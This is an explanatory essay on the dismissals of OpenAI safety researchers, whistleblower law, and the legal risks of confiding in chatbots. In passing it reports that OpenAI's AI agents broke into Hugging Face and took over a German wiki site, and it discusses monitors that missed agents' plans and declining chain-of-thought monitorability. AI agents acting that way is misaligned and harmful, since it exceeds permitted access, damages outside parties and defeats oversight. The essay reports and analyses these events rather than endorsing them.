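Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had accused him of leaking.

That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback about six months before the company raised it, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI at the time.

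By his account, he checked the document for sensitive information before sending it and removed a mention of a future computing cluster. The document linked to some internal slides, but the outsiders could not open the link. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He had not thought the dates were secret, because OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it wanted to solve the Superalignment team's problem within four years.

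That answers the point about the dates well, but it is weaker on the rest of the line, because outsiders cannot learn from one team's public goal how the whole company is preparing. The line was probably not a trade secret, but a typical lab contract would still make it confidential.

Aschenbrenner believes the document was not the main problem. *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024) summarises what Aschenbrenner told Patel about an earlier memo, in which he had warned that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so, and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before OpenAI dismissed him, its investigators asked about his views on safety and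 security and about his team's loyalty to the company. He says he was told that the memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning".

Mowshowitz thought this, if true, sounded like retaliation against a whistleblower, and wrote that he had seen no denial. The following month, OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

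Nobody has published a record of the dismissal meeting, so outsiders have to choose between his word and the company's. The two accounts may be closer than they look, because OpenAI could accept that managers were angry about the memo and still say they objected to his going to the board, not to its contents. That would be a poor defence, since the board oversees management and there is hardly a more suitable audience inside the company for an employee who thinks management is neglecting security. Even so, the law might not have helped him, because weak security is not necessarily illegal.

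### The sequence of events in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company asked the evaluator METR to investigate. Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. The dispute over their dismissal, and Wang's, developed over the next three months:

- Late August: METR releases its report on the break-in.
- 1 September: The Information publishes an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it had caused.
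- 12 September: Sam Altman says OpenAI will give outside evaluators more access.
- 1 October: *The Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has parted with three people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, adds that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg they had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models. Some of those details concerned how OpenAI's systems are built.
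- 7 October: An unnamed research leader at OpenAI sends staff a memo about the dismissals.
- 8 October: The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posts a separate account on X.
- 9 October: OpenAI replies publicly.
- 22 October: *The Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI's security staff had examined the researchers' use of the messaging app Signal.

The early reports treated the three as one case. Their own accounts describe three different ones.

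### Korbak and the METR investigation

Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He had helped find out why monitorability dropped in the Astra models. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had assigned him to be the technical point of contact for METR, an outside evaluator.

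He says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing.

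Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time, and that METR's trust depended on close communication. METR could presumably confirm or correct some of this, but it declined to comment to NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

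### Balesni and the work between companies

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for misalignment. Besides the investigation, he was leading an effort to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He says he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, and he denies sharing any.

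Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If that is right, he was more careful about permission than Aschenbrenner, who relied mostly on custom.

His assignment was also riskier because companies cannot agree on a common limit without talking to their competitors. To persuade another lab that monitorability is getting worse, a researcher would want to describe what he has seen in his own company's models. Altman or another executive could approve that disclosure, but it is much less clear that a researcher could approve it alone, even if his superiors supported the project.

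### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. She says OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email.

By her account, the executive had given her delegated access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to show who each one was for. One day she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She says she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove the access.

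If this is the whole story, her case has nothing to do with consulting outside experts, and dismissal seems a harsh response to a mistake she reported herself. Much of it should be easy to check, because OpenAI presumably still has her requests to IT and her message to the executive. OpenAI has not said publicly whether these exist or whether it accuses her of anything else.

### OpenAI's account

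OpenAI's explanation has stayed the same since the first reports. On 1 October, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement on 9 October, it called the investigation thorough and its policies clear (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

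OpenAI also denies retaliation. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the research leader wrote in the 7 October memo, adding that the company strongly agreed with what the three recommended. According to ABC News, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The first concrete detail came from a newspaper report on the researchers' use of Signal, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's security team asked all three to unlock their own phones. It discovered that some of them were using disappearing messages when they chatted with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but told the newspaper that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Nobody has reported which of the three used the setting or what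 the messages were about.

A company can have good reasons to say so little. It cannot describe a leaked design without leaking it again, and employers often keep quiet about former staff, partly because they could be sued. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI was not purging critics. In July, 394 of its employees signed a public petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI later backed a plan to do so. Wang had coined "pacing", the term that the petition made popular, but there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed her colleagues for signing it.

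Those reasons do not explain why OpenAI would refuse to tell the three themselves. It could send Korbak a list of the messages it objected to without revealing anything to anyone who had not already seen them. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns, but he expected it would not, because he considers the stated reasons a pretext. Only the researchers' side of this is public, so OpenAI may have told them more than they say.

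### Who, what, why and with whose permission

Much of the information needed to answer the four questions about these cases is still missing. The answers below come from the four former employees, except where they come from OpenAI or a news report.

| | Aschenbrenner | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard it? | Three outside researchers | METR | Outside safety organisations, and perhaps other companies | Nobody outside OpenAI |
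| What did it reveal? | Safety plans, including the line about AGI by 2027 or 2028 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but he says he removed sensitive details | Nothing, though she opened an executive's email |
| For what purpose? | Feedback on his ideas | Helping METR's investigation | Getting companies to keep models monitorable | Recruiting, then an accident |
| With whose authority? | No specific permission, but normal practice | His role as METR's technical contact | His managers, after discussion with executives and board members | The executive, who had delegated access |

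Aschenbrenner's case is the only one in which OpenAI has said what content it objected to, and the public knows this only because he repeated it. For the 2026 dismissals, OpenAI has not named the information, the outside organisation or the rules that each person broke. It has also not said whether it warned any of them first, which matters because repeated violations look much worse if someone was told to stop after the first one.

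The three also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board. They say that OpenAI never raised this with them and that they believe the assumption behind it is mistaken. They also deny being the source of The Information's article, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit models that people cannot monitor. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the news reports identify the source.

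### When sharing stops being part of the job

OpenAI does not appear to have denied that talking to METR was Korbak's job. Under terms like xAI's, that job probably authorised him to share a lot of information. But an employee's role usually makes it clearer whom they may talk to than what they may share.

Suppose a lab assigns an engineer to help an evaluator investigate an incident. She hands over the logs of what the AI agents did, as expected. The evaluator then asks why the company's monitor missed the agents' plans, and an honest answer depends on how the new model is built. Answering would help the investigation but may give away one of the company's most valuable designs, while refusing may lead the evaluator to publish a wrong conclusion. There is no public evidence that Korbak faced this choice, but anyone who does his job well probably will at some point.

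The engineer should ask somebody with authority before she answers, but investigations move quickly. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days of access to OpenAI's records. They would have got very few technical answers if each one had to wait two days for a lawyer. A company that wants a fast investigation has to let its staff use their judgment. It is unfair to dismiss them later for reasonable judgments that turned out to be unwelcome, though it is fair to dismiss someone who ignored a clear instruction. OpenAI says its policies were clear, and the researchers say it was still writing them. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the policies with their dates, without revealing what anyone told METR.

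In his letter, Balesni describes discussions with senior people and an "understanding" that they supported his work. Supporting a project is different from permitting someone to share a particular document. A manager who encourages the work may not have read the document, and may remember the conversation differently once security staff ask about it. One board member's backing also does not normally count as the company's consent. An executive's email approving the exact version he sent would be far better evidence, but he does not say in the letter whether he had one.

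He and Aschenbrenner both removed what they considered sensitive. That is good evidence that they meant no harm, but removing details has the same weakness as asking an abstracted question, because the employee decides what is sensitive and the employer can disagree afterwards. Aschenbrenner removed details about the computing cluster, but OpenAI objected to a date he had left in. He could have avoided that argument by first sending the edited version to a manager and asking for a written answer. This would have taken a day or two, and nobody needed the document urgently.

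Common practice protects employees least. Aschenbrenner said that people at OpenAI normally showed safety ideas to outsiders, and the three researchers said much the same about 2026. They may well be right. New employees learn what is allowed by watching their colleagues, and people stop treating a rule as binding if the company never enforces it. A court might consider such a practice if OpenAI sued for breach of contract, but the practice would help an employee much less against an at-will dismissal.

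Permission to talk to someone may not cover every way of doing so. Even if the chats with Greenblatt were about authorised work, OpenAI could object that they took place on an app it had not approved. It has a real interest in this, because a company under investigation needs to know what its staff have told the investigators, and disappearing messages prevent that. Disappearing messages are also a common privacy setting, so using them does not show that anyone had something to hide, but the setting may have deleted messages that would have cleared the sender. Employees who discuss work with an authorised evaluator are better off doing so where the company can see the conversation.

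That advice has a drawback, because an employee who knows that her managers can read every message will be less willing to tell an evaluator that those managers are wrong. In financial auditing, SEC rules address part of this problem by forbidding the directors and officers of public companies to mislead their auditors, including by leaving out important facts. METR came in at OpenAI's invitation and no such rule protected it, so it depended on what the company and its staff chose to tell it.

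Ana does not deal with evaluators. If her manager asked her to, she would need to know which subjects she may discuss, which app to use, and who can approve answers to unplanned questions. She should get this in an email before the first call. If nobody is willing to write that email, her permission is weaker than it sounded.

### Were they whistleblowers?

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the dismissals outrageous in response to the first reports. "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers," he wrote on X. He asked what OpenAI was hiding and said he would demand an answer.

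In an earlier letter about the Hugging Face incident, Casar had complained that OpenAI had not given members of Congress the information they requested in August, and asked for full responses by 15 September. OpenAI had also been slow to disclose other incidents. According to Nolan, it reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, which the public learned only from independent researchers. Casar therefore had grounds for suspicion, but no evidence that the three had told anyone about a hidden incident. Nolan notes that nothing published had connected what they allegedly shared to those incidents.

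Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the employees had shared or with whom. He wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. He thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them, but added that this did not make the dismissals right or acceptable.

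Bullock appears to be right about the law, based on the public facts. California's statute covers reports to an investigator only if the investigator is a fellow employee, and METR's staff did not work for OpenAI. Korbak might argue that METR was doing the work of an internal investigator, because OpenAI had brought it in to find out what went wrong, but that would not meet the statute's requirement.

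His view of what the law should be is more open to argument. A rule that protected every disclosure to any group calling itself an AI safety organisation would be far too broad, since a competitor could set one up. But Congress could protect employees who truthfully answer questions from an evaluator the company itself has admitted, within the subject of the evaluator's investigation, without protecting disclosures to anyone else. The company has already chosen to trust that evaluator and can require it to keep what it learns confidential. There would still be disputes about whether a particular answer was within the subject, but a court or an arbitrator could settle them, whereas OpenAI now settles them alone.

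"Whistleblower" may also be the wrong word for what the researchers say they did. In their letter, the three say they were doing their jobs with their superiors' knowledge, and they never claim to have disclosed wrongdoing. If they are right, OpenAI dismissed them for ordinary work, which would be unfair even if that work wasn't whistleblowing. The word fits Aschenbrenner better because of his security memo to the board, although the document OpenAI called a leak was a request for feedback.

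None of the three is known to have sued OpenAI. A lawsuit could force the company to produce its investigation file, but it might also reveal messages the researchers would prefer to keep private.

### The effect on people who stayed

Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal until the week of the dismissals. They argue that if conduct acceptable in September is a reason for dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Wang put it more bluntly on X, telling remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

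The evidence for this fear comes from three people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The fear is still plausible, whether or not OpenAI was right. Even if all three broke clear rules, a colleague who has weekly calls with an evaluator doesn't know which rules, so she can't tell whether she is breaking them too. The cautious choice is to say less, and she may do so about the problems the evaluator most needs to understand. OpenAI's assurance that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns would not help her much, because Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated.

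The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This is the most useful of their recommendations and the easiest to carry out. OpenAI could name the approved organisations and apps, list what always needs permission, and promise a warning for a first mistake in good faith. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations, so its staff can reasonably expect such rules.

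### Letting outside assessors in

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give auditors less access. OpenAI has denied that it is retreating. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and the company repeated that commitment after the dismissals. By late October it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and said it would give details in the following weeks, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic had said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR check its safety practices.

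Besides investigating the break-in, METR had already tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system with Redwood Research, from 21 July to 11 August. METR reported weaknesses in the version it examined. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR said it had not checked that claim. An assessor who comes in for three weeks can find a flaw, but can't find out afterward whether the company really fixed it unless somebody inside keeps talking to them.

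Permanent access would make assessors less dependent on people like Korbak, because they could read the company's records themselves and no employee would have to decide alone how much to tell them. An assessor with access like an employee's might find Ana's missing test result without her help. But a lab runs many tests, and the assessor may never open the right folder. Ana could tell the assessor where to look if her company's contract with it let any employee do so without asking a manager first. OpenAI has promised assessors access, but its staff would also need a promise about what they may tell them.

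## How private advice comes to light, and what each course can cost

OpenAI's security staff learned how its safety researchers had used Signal by asking them to unlock their personal phones. An employer can often discover a private conversation more easily, through its own computers, the wording of the question, or someone who repeats what was said. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order people to hand over much of what the employer hasn't found.

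### Devices, logs and people who talk

Ana's work laptop is a risky place to look for advice. The company owns it and can normally monitor what she does on it, including searching for employment lawyers or opening her personal email at lunch. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Glossary* recommends keeping anything connected with whistleblowing off work computers and suggests setting up a private email account from a library.

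Access logs are harder to avoid because they record ordinary work. Ana's name is probably already in the log for the missing test result, along with everyone else who opened the file. If she opens it three more times the evening before she sees a lawyer, the log will show that too.

The handbook also suggests photographing documents with a personal phone, because printing or emailing them could alert the employer. But the photograph leaves a trace too, since it is still a copy of a company file and the phone may automatically upload it to a cloud account. For someone who only wants advice, that risk outweighs the benefit.

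Even a question that leaves no trace on a computer can identify the person who asked it. Suppose six people know about the missing result, and four of them helped decide to leave it out. A question that criticises the omission probably came from one of the other two. *How to Stay Healthy and Well When an AI Frontier Lab Doesn't Like You*, a guide by a co-founder of the nonprofit More Light, makes the same point about journalists, who can promise to withhold a source's name but cannot stop readers from working it out by elimination.

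Advisers may also repeat what they are told. The guide warns about new acquaintances who take a sudden interest in someone's situation, and about well-meaning ones who pass on what they hear. Ana's friend has no professional duty to keep her confidence. If he tells his flatmate, who knows someone at the lab, the company could hear about it and Ana might never find out how.

The guide's author says that a lab leader made a veiled threat, and that several large law firms then refused to take the case because a senior executive from the lab had already consulted them. One firm noticed the conflict of interest only after it had taken all the details. The author believes the lab created these conflicts deliberately. That account is unverified, and large firms have enough technology clients for such conflicts to arise by chance. Either way, Ana should ask a firm about conflicts and get its answer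 in writing.

Courts can force the disclosure of conversations that everyone has kept confidential. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026), a woman suing her former employer for discrimination had to sign releases for her records from two therapists and a doctor. An employee's private information can also come out in a lawsuit between other parties. In October 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about how its employees used devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

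### How OpenAI looks for leakers

OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks, according to Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, published by The Information and based on one source. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to this version, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

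The method starts from a published text, so it couldn't be used on a private call between Ana and a lawyer. But if she tells the academic, who then posts online that a lab has dropped an alarming test from its safety report, a tool like OpenAI's could match the post to the test log and produce a list of people that includes Ana.

Such a list shows only who could have known. It would include a colleague who read the log and told nobody, but miss someone who heard about the result over lunch. Security staff would have to work out who talked by other means, such as interviews or requests to see phones.

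### Asking a chatbot

Ana might turn to a chatbot for advice because it costs little or nothing, is available at midnight, and may have more information about model evaluations than her lawyer does. But AI labs run the leading chatbots. If she describes the missing result to her own employer's chatbot, even from a personal account, she has given her employer a record of her doubts. If she uses a rival's, she has sent confidential information to a competitor.

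Even if no human at either company ever reads the chat, a contract like xAI's forbids the disclosure. Outten & Golden warned whistleblowers in 2025 that typing company information into a public AI tool may breach their confidentiality agreements. The firm has a commercial interest in discouraging chatbot use, since it sells similar advice to what chatbots give for free, but its warning is sound.

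Asking in general terms is safer, but the person asking may soon add details. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), the judge observed that chatbots simulate empathy and invite people to reveal sensitive things. Ana might start with a general question about safety reports, get a vague answer, and then add the figure needed for a useful one.

AI agents create a further risk because they can read files that the user never pastes into a chat. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential documents. He argued that he hadn't uploaded them because they stayed on his own drive. On 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that he had submitted them to an AI tool, according to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. The court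 order Tillman broke had its own clause on AI, so the ruling does not decide what counts as disclosure under an employment contract. But an employer could similarly argue that giving an agent access to Ana's notes counts as disclosing them.

She could run an open-weight model on her own computer, which would keep the information away from any AI company. But the record of the conversation would still be on the computer, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it.

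### *United States v. Heppner*

*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) was apparently the first US ruling on whether a person's conversations with a public chatbot are privileged. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that neither attorney–client privilege nor the work-product rule protected them.

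Rakoff thought that Claude not being a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He also held that the conversations were not confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy the company collected what users typed, used it to train Claude, and could disclose it to third parties, including regulators. He found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, but called this a closer question because Heppner had meant to talk to his lawyers afterwards.

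Sending the documents to the lawyers later did not make them privileged. Heppner also lost privilege over anything his lawyers told him that he typed into Claude. This may be the easiest mistake for an employee to make. If Ana pastes her lawyer's email into a chatbot and asks what it means, she may have to show that email to the company.

The work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, did not cover Heppner's documents either, because he had written them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

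Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant can under *Kovel*. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he also left open whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning extends to some business chatbots that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. If Ana used one provided by her employer, the employer might be able to read the chat without even going to court.

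Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, say the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege too. Rakoff's reasoning is weakest on confidentiality. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and asked whether everybody with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. But a court could reject that part of the ruling and still find against Ana, because Claude is not her lawyer.

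### Rulings that protected chats

On 10 February, the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled the other way in *Warner*. Sohyon Warner had no lawyer, and her former employer, Gilbarco, demanded all material about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti held that the material was work product. A person normally gives up that protection by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, but Patti wrote that chatbots "are tools, not persons".

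*Morgan*, decided in March, is closer to Ana's situation. Archie Morgan says the contractor V2X dismissed him partly because of his whistleblowing. The judge held that work-product protection could cover his use of AI, since a person without a lawyer has to act as both party and advocate. But the judge also ordered him to name any AI tool he had put V2X's confidential information into, and barred him from putting more of it into ordinary consumer chatbots.

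Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas court also disagreed with Rakoff, holding that a non-lawyer who shares information with ChatGPT does not necessarily lose work-product protection. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* adds that the court protected most of the chats but required a list of every document from the other side that had been entered into ChatGPT. In another case, a court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's account. Baker Donelson counted at least eight rulings on AI chats in about four months, all from trial courts and none yet reviewed by an appeals court.

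These decisions would probably not help Ana at this stage, because she is not preparing for a lawsuit. So her chat could lack protection even in a court that rejected *Heppner*.

Her chat might also reach strangers through a lawsuit. A court in a copyright case required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chat logs, according to McGrath North (2026). Even if a company removes users' names, a detailed description of an unpublished test could identify the lab and perhaps the employee.

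What Ana typed could then weaken her case. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, warns that a worker's first account to a chatbot may differ from what the worker later says in court. If Ana wrote, "This is probably nothing, but I'm angry with my manager," and later reported the omission, the company could quote that sentence to argue that she had no reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

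She can still use a chatbot for public information, such as the text of SB 53 or how to find an employment lawyer. She could also ask it the same question about the published safety report that she could safely ask the academic.

### What each course can cost

AIWI says that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, and that income averages 7 to 10 per cent less a year. It credits the fee range to a page titled "Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling", but names no source for the loss of income. It also does not say which workers the figures describe or over what period, so they are rough guides at best.

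The legal fees probably apply reasonably well to AI staff, because lawyers charge for their time and the same dispute takes about as long whatever the client earns. But a rich lab can afford to prolong a dispute, so fees could exceed the top of the range. The income figure applies much less well. Ten per cent of a $400,000 salary is $40,000 a year, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity, or about 50 years of that loss. An average also hides the difference between someone who finds a similar job within a month and someone who never works in the field again.

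If Ana stays silent, she pays no fees and her shares keep vesting. But her name stays in the access log, so if somebody else leaks the result, security staff may question her anyway. If a regulator investigates, she may have to explain what she knew. Staying silent also gives the company time to delete the evidence, even if only through routine file cleanup.

Legal advice costs an employee a consultation fee, or nothing if one of the nonprofits accepts her. The larger risk is that she asks someone her contract doesn't let her confide in and the company finds out. AIWI urges people to get legal advice before they do anything else and says that even a first consultation can prevent serious mistakes, but it cites no study showing that early advice changes outcomes. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because people who see a lawyer early may have more money or more serious cases than others.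 A simpler argument for going early is that most of the employees in the court cases described earlier got into trouble over copied files, which a lawyer can warn a client about in five minutes.

Reporting internally takes little effort and does not breach her contract. But unless she reports anonymously, it connects her name to the concern. The company might then dismiss her, and she would lose her unvested shares. Or her manager might give her worse reviews and duller projects, which are harder to challenge than a dismissal.

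Reporting to a regulator exposes her less, because she may be able to stay anonymous and the law is more likely to protect her. Her legal costs depend on whether there is a reward. Tech Worker Handbook says that lawyers who are paid only if the client wins normally take 33 to 40 per cent of the money the client receives. Under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the federal government, the whistleblower gets 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, and the lawyer's fee comes out of that share. AIWI gives 15 to 30 per cent as the lawyer's fee, which seems to be a mistake. It puts the average reward under the act at about $140,000. Reporting a safety concern that involves neither fraud on the government nor misled investors may bring no reward.

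Going public is the riskiest course for an employee. The company can sue her for breach of contract and, if she reveals a trade secret, for that as well, and neither of California's whistleblower statutes protects her. She may also need security, though few whistleblowers are likely to. The More Light guide says bodyguards cost a few thousand dollars a day, and its author was paying for protection out of savings.

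The effect on her reputation is less predictable. The handbook lists blackballing among the risks of whistleblowing, and only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an engineer has few other places to apply. But Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who exposed safety flaws in the company's image generator, still worked there when AIWI described his case. AIWI presents him as an example of whistleblowing that worked, so his experience may be unusual.

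Employees on work visas also face a deadline if they lose their jobs. Under federal regulations, workers on the common H-1B visa have generally had up to 60 days after their employment ends to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country, while a retaliation case can take years. The handbook raises the question of whether whistleblowing could affect a person's visa but doesn't answer it. If Ana needs a visa, she should see an immigration lawyer before she reports anything.

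### Proving retaliation

An employee can recover some of these losses if she proves that the company punished her for a protected disclosure. A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how difficult that can be. A senior safety executive had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her within weeks, according to Tech Policy Press. The company said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies the accusation.

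The timing fits either account. Managers may have wanted to remove an opponent and used the accusation as an excuse, or an employee may have made a genuine complaint in the same few weeks. It is also possible that the complaint was genuine but the company would have given her only a warning if she had not objected to the product. Even that could count as retaliation in California, where a protected disclosure only has to contribute to the dismissal. But she would first need to show that she had made such a disclosure, and objecting to a product is not necessarily reporting a violation of law.

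It would help to know when the complaint arrived, whether whoever decided to dismiss her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. OpenAI has most of that evidence and may be able to withhold some of it. In *Warner*, Patti let Gilbarco withhold two reports from its internal investigations because privilege and the work-product rule protected them. Warner knew whom the investigators had interviewed and could have questioned those people herself, but did not.

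V2X's defence against Morgan resembles OpenAI's. V2X says it dismissed him for legitimate reasons, after a complaint about him and interviews with more than 30 witnesses. The interviews may show a careful investigation or a determined search for grounds to dismiss him, and a former employee without a lawyer would struggle to show which.

Private advice makes retaliation even harder to prove. If Ana has spoken only to her lawyer and the company dismisses her a week later, she will struggle to connect the two events. She is safer if the company knows nothing until she reports, but after that she needs dated proof that it knew, such as an email to a named manager. The handbook also recommends keeping a dated journal of events. She should write it assuming that the company's lawyers may one day read it.

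### The traces Ana would leave

This table assumes that Ana uses her own devices and copies no files.

| What Ana does | What the company could notice | What a court could later demand |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Her name in the test's access log | Her testimony about what she saw |
| Sees her own lawyer | Normally nothing | Usually the fact and date of the meeting, but not the advice |
| Sends Third Opinion an abstracted question | Nothing, unless someone recognises the question | Any copies that still exist |
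| Asks her friend or the academic | Whatever they repeat | Their messages and testimony |
| Asks a chatbot | The chat, if the company runs the chatbot | The chat, from her or possibly from the provider |
| Reports internally | The report, and her name unless it is anonymous | The report and the company's response |
| Reports to a regulator | Possibly nothing until the regulator asks about the test | Her copy of the report, unless privilege or another rule protects it |
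| Talks to a journalist | The article, which security staff can compare with internal files | Her messages, though the journalist may fight a subpoena |

Ana can set her messages to disappear while there is no dispute, but once she expects a lawsuit she has to keep anything relevant, including an embarrassing chat. Deleting the chat at that point could hurt her case more than its contents would.
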